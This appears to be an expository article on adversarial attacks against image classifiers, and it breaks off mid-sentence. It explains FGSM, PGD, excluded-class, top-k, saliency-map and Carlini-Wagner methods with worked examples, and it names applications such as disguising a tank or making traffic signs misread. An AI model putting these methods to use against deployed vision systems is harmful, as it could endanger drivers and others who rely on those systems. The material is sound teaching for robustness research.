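# Adversarial perturbations against image classifiers: forcing a chosen label, ruling labels out, and probing the decision boundary

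## Classifiers, decision boundaries and small perturbations

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "stop sign". An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the picture, deliberately computed to make the classifier return a wrong label. People often cannot see the change. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and the definition has hardly changed in over a decade. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes it as a natural-looking input, very close to a real one, for which the network's output is wrong.

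The attacker changes only the input to an already trained classifier. The taxonomy of the US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies this as an evasion attack, as opposed to a poisoning attack, which corrupts the data or the model during training.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey-scale image of *h* by *w* pixels has *hw* numbers, one brightness per pixel, and a colour image has 3*hw*, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, follow the usual convention of scaling every value to lie between 0 and 1. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space. Similar images are often nearby points, and changing an image moves it to a different point.

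The classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit, from this point. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each by their sum, which yields positive numbers that add up to 1 and that people read as probabilities. The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit because softmax preserves order. The classifier thus divides the input space into regions, one or more per label. The label changes at the decision boundary, the set of points where the two highest logits are equal. The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. It is positive where the label is right, zero on the boundary, and negative where the label is wrong.

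Training needs a measure of error, called the loss, which is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and change the input to raise the loss, as described in the lecture notes of Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*. Both use gradients. The attacker's gradient, taken with respect to the input, is a list with one number per pixel value, each giving the rate at which the loss (or a logit) rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients in training, also computes this one efficiently, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The gradient describes the slope only at the current image,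 and the slope may differ a few steps away.

### An example with two pixels and three classes

Nobody can picture 784 dimensions, so take an image of two pixels, x = (0.5, 0.5), and a classifier with three classes whose logits are

$$z_A = 0, \qquad z_B = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 4.5, \qquad z_C = -x_1 + 0.1.$$

At x the logits are 0, −1 and −0.4, so the classifier correctly labels x as A, with a margin of 0.4. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.49, 0.18 and 0.33, so the loss is −ln 0.49, or about 0.71.

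Each logit is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere and equals its weights, (3, 4) for B and (−1, 0) for C. Brightening the second pixel by 0.01 raises B's logit by 0.04 and leaves C's unchanged. The classifier assigns B in the corner where both pixels are bright, beyond the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 4.5. It assigns C in a strip along the dark edge, where x₁ is below 0.1, and A in the rest of the square.

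B's region is closer to x than C's, even though C has the second-highest logit at x and B's is lower. This is because B's logit rises by 5 per unit of distance along its gradient (the length of the vector (3, 4)), while C's rises by only 1 along its own. The example leaves out the fact that logits in a real network are nonlinear, so their gradients change from point to point.

### How big is a change?

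An attacker who may change anything can swap in another picture, so the definition needs a measure of the perturbation's size. The usual measures are norms of the perturbation δ, the list of changes to the pixel values. The table compares two perturbations of a 28 × 28 grey-scale image.

| Norm | What it measures | Four pixels changed by 0.5 | All 784 pixels changed by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of pixels changed | 4 | 784 |
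| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 2 | 24.6 |
| L2 | ordinary straight-line distance | 1 | 0.88 |
| L-infinity | largest change to any pixel value | 0.5 | 0.031 |

Under L2 the two changes are about the same size. Under L-infinity the four-pixel change is sixteen times as large as the other, and under L0 it is tiny. They also look different. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field by two of its early researchers, reports that attacks with an L1 limit tend to alter a few pixels strongly, like salt and pepper, while those with L2 and L-infinity limits tend to spread a faint change over the whole image.

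The figure 8/255 comes from the way computers store pictures. An ordinary image file keeps each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, so one storage step becomes 1/255. An L-infinity limit, or budget (written ε), of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by at most eight steps, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Budgets quoted on different scales cannot be compared directly. For example, the best-known picture from Goodfellow and colleagues, a photograph altered to fool the network GoogLeNet, has ε = 0.007, which is one storage step after that network's own conversion of pixel values. They also argue that no sensible classifier should depend on changes smaller than one step, because the file would have discarded that detail.

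### Two goals and two optimisation problems

A chosen-class attack succeeds only if the model outputs a specific label picked in advance. An excluded-class attack succeeds if the model outputs any label outside an excluded set, which usually contains just the true label. Most papers call these attacks "targeted" and "untargeted". Biggio and Roli use "error-specific" and "error-generic" instead, because older work on security had already used "targeted" for attacks on particular users or samples.

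Whichever the goal, the attacker can pose the problem in two ways. One fixes the budget and looks for the worst loss inside it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \text{loss}(x + \delta,\, y),$$

where y is the true label. (For a chosen class t, the attacker minimises loss(x + δ, t) instead.) The other fixes success and looks for the smallest change that achieves it:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that the label of } x + \delta \text{ meets the goal.}$$

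In both, x + δ must remain a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1.

In the budget form, with A excluded and an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the worst point for the two-pixel image is (0.6, 0.6). The loss rises from 0.71 to 0.85, but B's logit is still −0.3 and the label is still A. With a budget of 0.15, the worst point is (0.65, 0.65), where B's logit is 0.05 and the label changes to B. The smallest successful perturbation therefore has an L-infinity size between 0.1 and 0.15. The point (0.65, 0.65) doesn't help an attacker who wants the label C, which requires darkening the first pixel by more than 0.4.

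So running the search with increasing budgets brackets the minimum distance, provided that each run finds the worst point within its budget. This can be checked here because the logits are linear. For a deep network, the search usually has no such guarantee, which affects how to interpret the two statistics that most experiments report. The attack success rate is the share of attempted images on which an attack reaches its stated goal. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within a budget, so a better attack could lower it.

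### The discovery

Two groups independently arrived at these problems in 2013, each at a different form. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were trying to understand what deep networks learn. They used an approximate optimiser to search for the smallest L2 change that would move an image into a chosen class. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group expected the object or its background to change visibly, but found changes that the eye could barely detect. In their demonstration, AlexNet, an influential image network, classified every altered picture as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 randomly chosen examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the steps in which pixel values are stored. The group also introduced the term "adversarial examples".

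They also compared computed perturbations with random noise. For a small MNIST network with two hidden layers, computed perturbations with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel produced errors on every training image. Random noise of size 0.1 produced none, and noise of size 0.3 produced errors on 5%. The network was therefore much more robust to random changes than to computed ones. Researchers still dispute why small changes in particular directions cause errors.

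The other group came from computer security. A detector of malicious PDF files, built on a nonlinear classifier, had seemed almost immune to evasion, because the most aggressive strategy its designers could think of got only 0.025% of malicious files through. Biggio and Roli recall wondering whether the attack was at fault, since it suited linear classifiers better, and deciding to follow the gradient of the nonlinear one. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) therefore minimises the classifier's score for the true class within a maximum distance, which is the budget form. It illustrates this with a linear classifier trained on 100 MNIST digits to separate 3s from 7s, allowing a total change of 5,000 grey levels across the image. (Changing all 784 pixels by eight levels each would total 6,272.) The classifier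 reliably took the altered 3 for a 7, though the image only weakly resembled a 7.

They did not stop at the decision boundary because a defender can undo a bare crossing by shifting the classifier's threshold slightly, so a practical attacker pushes on to a confident error. Biggio and Roli later complained more generally that people wrongly believe adversarial examples must be minimal. They argue that minimum distance is a good measure of a model's sensitivity, but that a security test should let the attacker use the whole budget and should plot accuracy as the budget grows. That seems right, and it is one reason to keep the two forms separate when comparing results.

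Studies from 2004 onwards had already shown that a few well-chosen words could get spam past linear filters, so neither group was the first to fool a classifier by calculation. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) still need to correct the belief that the field began with deep networks in 2014.

### What the attacker knows

Everything so far assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. NIST's definition also includes knowledge of the training data and the model's design. Few outsiders know that much about a commercial system, but NIST gives the main reason for studying this case anyway: it tests a model against the worst adversary.

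With score access, an attacker can only submit images and read the confidence scores that come back; with label-only access, the attacker sees just the winning label. If an attacker with score access brightens the second pixel of the two-pixel image by 0.01, they see the probability of B rise slightly. An attacker with label-only access sees "A" both before and after the change, and learns nothing more until a query crosses a boundary.

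An attacker without full access to a classifier can train a substitute model, attack that with full access, and hope that the result transfers to the real one. Biggio and colleagues tried this on PDF detectors in 2013 and found that substitutes trained on only 100 files worked almost as well as the real classifier's gradients. NIST uses "gray-box" for in-between cases, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Biggio and Roli point out that even an attacker with "zero knowledge" of an image classifier knows what the system is for, roughly what data went into it, and that its inputs are pixels.

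### When a small change alters the true label

The budget is supposed to guarantee that the picture still shows the same thing, but Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm matches human perception perfectly. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two kinds of error that can occur within a budget. The ordinary kind is a sensitivity-based example, in which the model's label changes although people would still give the original one. In an invariance-based example, theperturbation changes the label people would give, but the model's label stays the same. One of their examples turns a handwritten 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels. A model that still labels the image 3 is now wrong, but a standard robustness test would count that label as correct.

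To measure how often this can happen, they altered MNIST digits within L-infinity budgets of 0.3 and 0.4, partly with an algorithm and partly by hand in a pixel editor. They then showed the results to 40 people and counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the viewers agreed on a new label.

| L-infinity budget | Algorithm: digits that changed label for people | Hand edits: digits that changed label for people |
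|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They then tested a model with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test digits, no change within 0.4 could move its output away from the original label. On the digits altered by the algorithm, it gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with the human viewers 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed the wrong property, because some of those labels should have changed. On the algorithm's successful changes at 0.4, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, compared with 8% for one of the models built to resist perturbations.

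One of the researchers made the edits by hand with the aim of changing the digit, so the 88% figure measures what the budget permits and is little evidence of what an ordinary attack would do. A budget of 0.4 is also very large, equal to 102 of the 255 storage steps. Goodfellow and colleagues had defended 0.25 on MNIST, arguing that nearly all its pixels are either ink or blank paper and that people read the altered digits easily. The human study does not contradict them at 0.25, but it makes budgets much above that hard to defend.

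There is less evidence on whether small perturbations change the true label of a photograph. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, and other work in which 25/255 reliably misled people on small photographs. They also cite defences that aimed at 32/255, a size at which a perturbation can blend one class into another. None of their examples is as small as 8/255, and the assumption that the true label survives looks reasonable at that size. From about 16/255 upwards, someone should look at the perturbed images to check that the label still holds.

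One of their examples replaces the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. The change has an L2 norm of 19, yet random noise with the same norm is invisible. A better norm would not remove the problem altogether. Suppose that, under some distance, every picture of a goldfinch were closer to every other goldfinch than to anything else, and likewise for all the other classes. One could then label any new picture without error by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour, so finding such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

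## Forcing any label except the excluded ones

When only the true label is excluded, the attacker can look for whatever change raises the loss most within the budget.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

For a deep network nobody can usually solve that maximisation exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore replaced the loss with a straight-line approximation around the current image. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, then

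$$\text{loss}(x+\delta,\, y) \approx \text{loss}(x, y) + \sum_j g_j \delta_j.$$

An L-infinity budget of ε lets each δⱼ take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the other pixels do. Each product gⱼδⱼ is largest when δⱼ has size ε and the same sign as gⱼ, and it then equals ε|gⱼ|. So the best perturbation for the approximate loss is

$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(g),$$

and it raises that loss by ε times the L1 norm of the gradient. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, and it costs one run of backpropagation. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the full budget, even if the loss hardly depends on it, because an L-infinity limit gives no credit for moving a pixel less.

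For the two-pixel image x = (0.5, 0.5), with the true label A and a budget of 0.2, the gradient of the loss is the sum of the gradients of B's and C's logits, each weighted by its probability (A's logit is constant and adds nothing):

$$g = 0.18 \times (3, 4) + 0.33 \times (-1, 0) \approx (0.21,\, 0.72).$$

Both entries of the gradient are positive, so FGSM brightens both pixels by 0.2 and moves the input to (0.7, 0.7). B's logit rises from −1 to 0.4 while A's stays at 0, so the classifier now returns B. The approximation gives a loss of 0.90 at this point, but the true loss is 1.11 because the loss curves upwards. This error doesn't matter here because the attacker only needs the right direction.

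B's logit has risen by 1.4, which is ε times the L1 norm of its weights, 0.2 × (3 + 4). Goodfellow and colleagues point out that, in general, a logit with n weights of average size m can shift by εmn even though no pixel changes by more than ε. If the weights average 0.01 in size and ε is 8/255, the largest shift is 0.25 for a 28 × 28 grey-scale image and 47 for a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values. Random noise that moves each of those 150,528 values up or down by 8/255 mostly cancels out, and typically shifts the logit by about 0.12 if the weights are similar in size.

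For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The same budget made a deeper network trained on all ten digits misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The weakness of a single step became clear on larger networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that FGSM produced errors on about 63% to 69% of ImageNet photographs for every budget from 2/255 to 32/255, so a sixteenfold increase in the budget made little difference. The most likely reason is that the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the slope far from it, so a long step in that direction may overshoot the region of misclassified images or miss it to one side.

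### Many small steps: projected gradient descent

The obvious fix is to take short steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) called this the basic iterative method in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. At each iteration, they changed every colour value by 1 on the 0–255 scale, then clipped it to stay within the budget and the valid range. With a budget of 8, a value of 3 must stay between 0 and 11. Their rule of thumb gives ten iterations at that budget, two more than a value needs to reach the edge. On ImageNet, the method beat FGSM at budgets below 48. Above that it stopped improving, while FGSM damaged the images so much that people couldn't recognise them either.

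Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the same procedure as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimisation under constraints, and started it from random points. (The attacker climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be more accurate, but the name has stuck.) The attack runs as follows:

1. Pick a random point within the budget around the original image.
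2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and move each pixel by a step size α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result, which means replacing it with the nearest point that respects the budget and the valid pixel range. Under an L-infinity limit, this is just clipping each value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, or until the label changes.
5. Restart from another random point and keep the best result of all the runs.

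As a formula, with Π for the projection, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \text{loss}(x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

In the two-pixel case, let the budget be 0.2 again, the step size 0.05, and the random start (0.4, 0.4). The gradient there has signs (−, +), because C is much more probable than B at that point and darkening the first pixel favours C. The first two steps lead to (0.3, 0.5). The third step would take the first pixel to 0.25, outside the budget, so the projection returns it to 0.3 while the second pixel keeps rising. At (0.3, 0.6), B has become probable enough to turn the first sign positive. Both pixels now brighten, the label changes to B on the tenth step, and the search settles at (0.7, 0.7) on the twelfth. A single long step from (0.4, 0.4) with the initial signs would have ended at (0.3, 0.7), which the classifier still labels A.

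Restarts guard against a run that stops at a local maximum, where no small step raises the loss although a higher point exists elsewhere. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues took five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starts. The runs ended at many different points, roughly as far apart as random points within the budget would be, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss would not find much better maxima than PGD does, though they accepted that a few isolated better maxima might exist.

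The conjecture has held up fairly well on their own MNIST model. They reported an accuracy of just over 89% under their strongest attacks, at a budget of 0.3. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, lowered that to 88.21% using ordinary PGD with better settings. They also found that the usual settings (sign steps of about a tenth of the budget, with the usual loss) were never the best choice on any model or dataset they had tried over the previous year. They usually start with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each pixel to past gradients, and cut the step size tenfold halfway through and again at three-quarters. A claim that a model "resists PGD" therefore means little without the settings.

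### Which loss to climb

Those 100,000 runs all climbed the same loss, so their agreement cannot reveal what a different loss would have found. The loss introduced earlier, minus the logarithm of the true class's probability, is called cross-entropy. In terms of the logits z, it is

$$-z_y + \ln \sum_i e^{z_i}.$$

The main alternative is the margin loss, which is simply the highest wrong logit minus the true one:

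$$\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y.$$

It is the negative of the margin, so it turns positive exactly when the label changes. Cross-entropy has no such threshold. The two-pixel image is classified correctly with a loss of 0.71, and when there are many classes, an image can have a much higher loss and still be classified correctly.

The two losses also move the search in different directions. The gradient of cross-entropy takes in all the wrong classes, each weighted by its probability, whereas the margin loss considers only the leading wrong class. At x = (0.5, 0.5) that is C, so the gradient of the margin loss is (−1, 0). An attack that starts at x with a budget of 0.2 darkens the first pixel to 0.3 and stops there, with the image still labelled A, because C's region begins at 0.1. Random starts help somewhat. The margin loss leads to B from about a fifth of the allowed square, where B's logit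 is already higher than C's, so ten restarts would find B about 89% of the time. Cross-entropy leads to (0.7, 0.7) from every starting point in the square.

Gowal and colleagues described the same trap in one dimension and measured how common it is. They drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes and attacked each one that had an adversarial example within the budget. PGD with two restarts succeeded 96.16% of the time, but only 92.39% when just one of the two wrong classes was within reach, as in the two-pixel case. Cross-entropy can also have several local maxima on a linear classifier, so it doesn't guarantee success either. Searching towards each wrong class separately removes the problem for linear models.

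When a model is very confident, the gradient of cross-entropy is close to zero because the probabilities of all the wrong classes are close to zero. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in deep learning, the true class's probability in a two-class model rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17, and part of the gradient vanishes. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) traces overestimates of robustness to rounding errors of this kind. The gradient of the margin loss does not shrink with confidence. Gowal and colleagues found that the two losses usually perform about equally well and that the margin loss is sometimes slightly better, so it is probably worth testing a model with both.

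### Excluding more than the true label

Some attackers have more than one label to avoid. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Selective Untargeted Evasion Attack*, give the example of a tank with a modified cover. The enemy's classifier must not return "tank", but "armoured vehicle" or "self-propelled gun" would be nearly as bad for the crew. If E is the set of excluded labels, the attack succeeds when the highest logit outside E exceeds every logit inside it:

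$$\max_{i \notin E} z_i > \max_{j \in E} z_j.$$

Raising the loss of the true label is then the wrong objective. Suppose the attacker of the two-pixel image must avoid both A and B. FGSM on the ordinary loss still moves the image to (0.7, 0.7), where the label is B. The attacker can instead use the combined probability of A and B and raise the loss −ln(p_A + p_B). The gradient at x is then about (−0.59, −0.35), so the attack darkens both pixels. A budget of 0.2 is still too small to reach C, but the attack now moves the image toward it.

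Kwon and colleagues minimise a loss of this type, which combines the size of the distortion with the probability of the avoided classes. Their attack succeeded on 100% of attempts on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, with average distortions of 1.325 and 34.762 respectively. If both figures are L2 distances, the CIFAR-10 figure must refer to colour values from 0 to 255, which makes it about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 34.762 on the 0-to-1 scale would mean a typical change of 0.63 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image, which would make the picture unrecognisable.

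An attack that seeks the smallest successful distortion, with no fixed budget, can usually enlarge the change until it works, so the size of the distortion is more informative than the 100% success rate. Both datasets have only ten classes, and neither includes tanks. Excluding three digits leaves seven other labels, but excluding dozens of military vehicles might leave only labels that are very different from a tank. The experiments also altered image files, whereas a painted cover would have to work from many angles. They show that a loss function can handle a list of excluded labels, but give little evidence of how hard the tank problem is.

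*Group-based Robustness* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) works on a larger scale and lists the labels that would serve the attacker rather than the ones to exclude. In one example, the attacker wants cars to brake suddenly, and succeeds if the classifier reads a 60 km/h sign as a stop, no-entry or no-vehicles sign, or as a limit of 20 or 30. The dataset has 43 types of traffic sign, so the other 38 are in effect excluded.

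They propose two losses for the attacker to minimise. The first, MDMAX, finds the highest permitted logit and adds up the amounts by which excluded logits exceed it:

$$\sum_{j \in E} \max\left(0,\; z_j - \max_{i \notin E} z_i\right).$$

They also add a tiny constant to rule out ties. The sum reaches zero exactly when the attack succeeds. The second, MDMUL, computes such a sum for each permitted label and adds the logarithms of the sums. If any permitted label scores higher than all the excluded ones, its sum is zero and the total falls to minus infinity.

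When only A is excluded, MDMAX is the same as the margin loss until the attack succeeds, so its step from x moves towards C and fails in the same way. MDMUL gives weight to both wrong labels. Its gradient at x is (−0.5, −4), and the attacker is minimising the loss, so the sign step brightens both pixels and reaches B. One example can't rank the two losses in general, but it shows that the choice between them can determine whether an attack succeeds.

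In Lin and colleagues' experiments, attacks with these losses found about as many successful perturbations as separate attacks on every permitted label, with as little as 1/n of the computation for n permitted labels. They took the same time as attacking one permitted label picked at random and succeeded up to 15 times as often.

Lin and colleagues also checked whether the ordinary measure of robustness, which excludes only the true label, predicts how well a model withstands the braking attack. For each of twelve combinations of network design and norm, they trained 100 traffic-sign models that differed only in their random initial weights. The correlation between the two kinds of robustness was always between −0.4 and 0.4, so models with similar ordinary robustness could differ considerably in their robustness to the braking attack. However, correlations are bound to be weak when models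 barely vary on one of the measures, and models that differ only in their initial weights probably don't vary much. Comparing quite different defences might show a closer link.

### Pushing the true label out of the top k

Image search engines and labelling services often return several likely labels. An attacker who moves "tank" from first to second place gains little, and needs to remove it from the top k labels.

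Hu, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *TkML-AP*, write this goal as a loss that generalises the margin. This loss is the true label's score minus the (k+1)-th highest score, or zero if that difference is negative. If an image has several true labels, such as "person" and "horse", the loss uses the highest-scoring of them, so it reaches zero only when all of them have dropped out of the top k. A ranking changes in jumps and gives poor gradients, so Hu and colleagues minimise a smoother upper bound on this loss instead.

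Pushing towards the nearest wrong class may not be enough, because the same change can lower the scores of other wrong classes. *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) addresses this with kFool, which takes the directions towards the k nearest decision boundaries, scales each to length 1, adds them and moves the image along the sum, repeating as needed. For the two-pixel image and k = 2, the directions are (0.6, 0.8) towards B and (−1, 0) towards C. Moving along their sum, (−0.4, 0.8), raises both logits. Even so, the attack can't succeed here, because A comes third only if the first pixel is below 0.1 and the second exceeds 1.05, which no valid image allows.

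| Goal for the two-pixel image | Label that meets it | L-infinity budget needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude A | B | just over 0.14 |
| Exclude A and C | B | just over 0.14 |
| Exclude A and B | C | just over 0.4 |
| Push A out of the top two | none | impossible |

Real networks take many more pixels as input. Tursynbek and colleagues set FGSM to a strength at which it changed the top label of 90% of MNIST digits, and found that it pushed the true label out of the top five in only 6% of cases, compared with 44% on CIFAR-10. kFool pushed it out of the top five for over 99% of images in both datasets. On ImageNet, kFool's perturbations had an average L2 norm of 0.6% of the image's, compared with nearly 1% for FGSM. A slower optimiser found perturbations about half the size of kFool's, but took 33 seconds per image instead of 0.7.

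They also found single perturbations that work on most images. One, computed for the network MobileNetV2 with a limit of 10/255, pushed the true label out of the top three for 86% of 40,000 ImageNet photographs that were not used to compute it.

### The husky and the malamute

ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes include both the Siberian husky and the Alaskan malamute, two wolf-like sled dogs. An attack that excludes only the true label succeeds if it makes a classifier mistake one for the other. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) calls such confusion easy to cause and relatively benign. Kurakin and colleagues had already complained that attacks on ImageNet can produce these uninteresting mistakes, so they targeted the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

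Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, measured how often it happens. They started from 19,025 photographs that seven networks all classified correctly, computed perturbations on one network and tested them on the others. This gave 289,244 adversarial examples that fooled a network. In 71% of cases, the wrong label had already been among that network's top five for the unaltered photograph. Many also stayed within the same family of animals:

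| Original photograph | Classes in the group | Wrong label in the same group | Expected if wrong labels were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and other canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Cats and other felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Hoofed mammals | 17 | 44.3% | 1.6% |

The last column assumes that each of the 999 wrong labels is equally likely. These figures come from perturbations transferred from one network to another, with a large budget of 38/255, so attacks computed directly on the network under test may produce labels less related to the correct one. Ordinary mistakes also tend to stay among related classes. *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (2022) compares two networks trained on the same photographs. One chose among ten broad groups and was right 96.5% of the time, while the other chose among 253 detailed classes and was right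 71.2% of the time.

The relabelled husky still shows that a change too small to matter to a person can alter the model's answer, but it is poor evidence of danger. Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether confusing two brown dogs should count as much as misreading a road sign, as it does in a plain attack success rate.

Excluding the whole group fixes this without forcing the attacker to choose a particular label. Suppose a model gives "husky" a probability of 0.6, "malamute" 0.3, other dogs 0.05 and everything else 0.05. Moving 0.2 from "husky" to "malamute" changes the label, but the combined probability of the dogs remains 0.95, so an attack that excludes all dogs has made no progress. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) sorts the 1,000 ImageNet labels into 11 such groups and excludes every label in the original label's group. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of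 Deep Neural Networks* (2021) applies the same idea to testing defences by singling out errors that cross from one broad class to another.

The right groups depend on what the classifier is for. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* also considers 365 kinds of scene, which it divides into 60 private ones and 305 others. Someone hiding private photographs from an automatic scanner gains nothing if the label changes from one private scene to another, however different the two places look. Grouping traffic signs by resemblance would naturally put all speed limits together, but one of the errors that Lin and colleagues' attacker wants is for a 120 km/h sign to be read as 20. A test that excluded all speed limits would count that attack as a failure.

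## Forcing a chosen label

An excluded-class attack is over as soon as any permitted label comes out on top. An attacker who needs one particular label, t, must bring the image to a point where t's logit beats all the others:

$$z_t > z_i \quad \text{for every } i \neq t.$$

With 1,000 classes that makes 999 conditions, and overtaking the true class meets only one of them.

The gradient methods need little alteration. The attacker computes the loss for t instead of the true label, and moves down it instead of up. FGSM becomes

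$$x' = x - \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \text{loss}(x,\, t)\right),$$

and PGD changes in the same way.

For the two-pixel image x = (0.5, 0.5), forcing B requires raising B's logit by just over 1. Brightening both pixels by ε raises it by 7ε, so an L-infinity budget just above 1/7, or about 0.143, is enough. Forcing C requires lowering the first pixel below 0.1, a change of more than 0.4, whatever the second pixel's value. Forcing C therefore requires a budget almost three times as large as forcing B.

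The gradient of C's loss at x is about (1.21, 0.72), so the attack darkens both pixels. Darkening the second pixel doesn't raise C's logit. It only lowers B's, although B isn't preventing the classifier from choosing C. This unnecessary change doesn't increase the L-infinity distance from x, but it increases the L2 distance from 0.4 at (0.1, 0.5) to 0.57 at (0.1, 0.1).

### Trading distance against loss

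Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest L2 change that produces the label t. The label jumps from one class to another, so it has no useful gradient, and they replaced the condition on it with a penalty:

$$\min_{r} \; c\,\|r\| + \text{loss}(x+r,\, t), \qquad x + r \in [0,1]^m,$$

where r is the perturbation and m is the number of pixel values. A large c makes distance expensive and holds the image near its starting point. A small c lets it travel deep into t's region. They solved this for various values of c with box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from recent gradients and keeps every variable between fixed limits. (They write of finding the smallest c that works. Since c multiplies the distance here, the closest adversarial example must come from the largest.)

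They add that the method would be exact if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima). This claim is true for two classes but not quite for three. The two-pixel classifier has a convex loss, yet the search for C ends near (0.10, 0.41), at a distance of 0.411 when 0.4 would be enough. This is again because lowering B's probability lowers the loss.

Deep networks have non-convex losses, so the method finds only an approximate solution. Goodfellow and colleagues say that it finds adversarial examples reliably, but that generating them throughout training took too much computation to be practical at the time.

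### Changing few pixels: the saliency-map attack

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, aimed for a small L0 norm instead: alter as few pixels as possible, each as strongly as necessary. Their attack starts from the Jacobian, a table with one row per class and one column per pixel, which lists how fast each output rises as each pixel brightens. From it they compute a score for every pixel i:

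$$S_i = \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i} \cdot \Big| \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i} \Big|$$

if brightening the pixel raises t's output and lowers the sum of the others, and zero if it fails either test. The attack turns the best pixels fully white, recomputes the Jacobian, and repeats until the label is t or too many pixels have changed. A mirror-image version turns pixels black.

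Few pixels pass both tests alone, so the attack scores them in pairs. In an example from the paper, one pixel raises the target by 5 but also raises the others by 0.1, and a second lowers the others by 6 but also lowers the target by 0.5. Each pixel fails one test, but together they raise the target by 4.5 and lower the others by 5.9, so the pair scores well.

Scoring single pixels is enough for the two-pixel image. When the attack darkens pixels to force C, the first pixel scores 1 × 3 = 3 and the second scores 0, so the attack blackens the first pixel and succeeds with one change. When it brightens pixels to force B, it again picks the first pixel, which scores 3 × 1 = 3. Brightening the second pixel would raise B's logit faster, but that pixel scores 0 because brightening it doesn't change C's logit.

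Papernot and colleagues tried to turn 30,000 MNIST digits into each of the nine other digits. They succeeded in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts, changing an average of 32 of the 784 pixels (4.02%). Blackening pixels instead of whitening them worked in only 64.7% of a smaller set of attempts. The whitened pixels are visible as speckles, so the researchers also asked people to read the digits. People correctly read 90% of the digits in which the attack had altered no more than about 14% of the pixels, compared with 95% of the originals.

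The digits 1 and 7 were the hardest targets to produce, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy. This is probably because a 1 or a 7 contains little ink, and this version of the attack can only add ink. The researchers also point to the starting digit, because the number of pixels needed to leave the original class varied a lot, while the number then needed to reach the target stayed similar.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

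Carlini and Wagner returned to Szegedy's problem and examined each part of it: the loss, the limits on pixel values and the constant c. Their L2 attack solves

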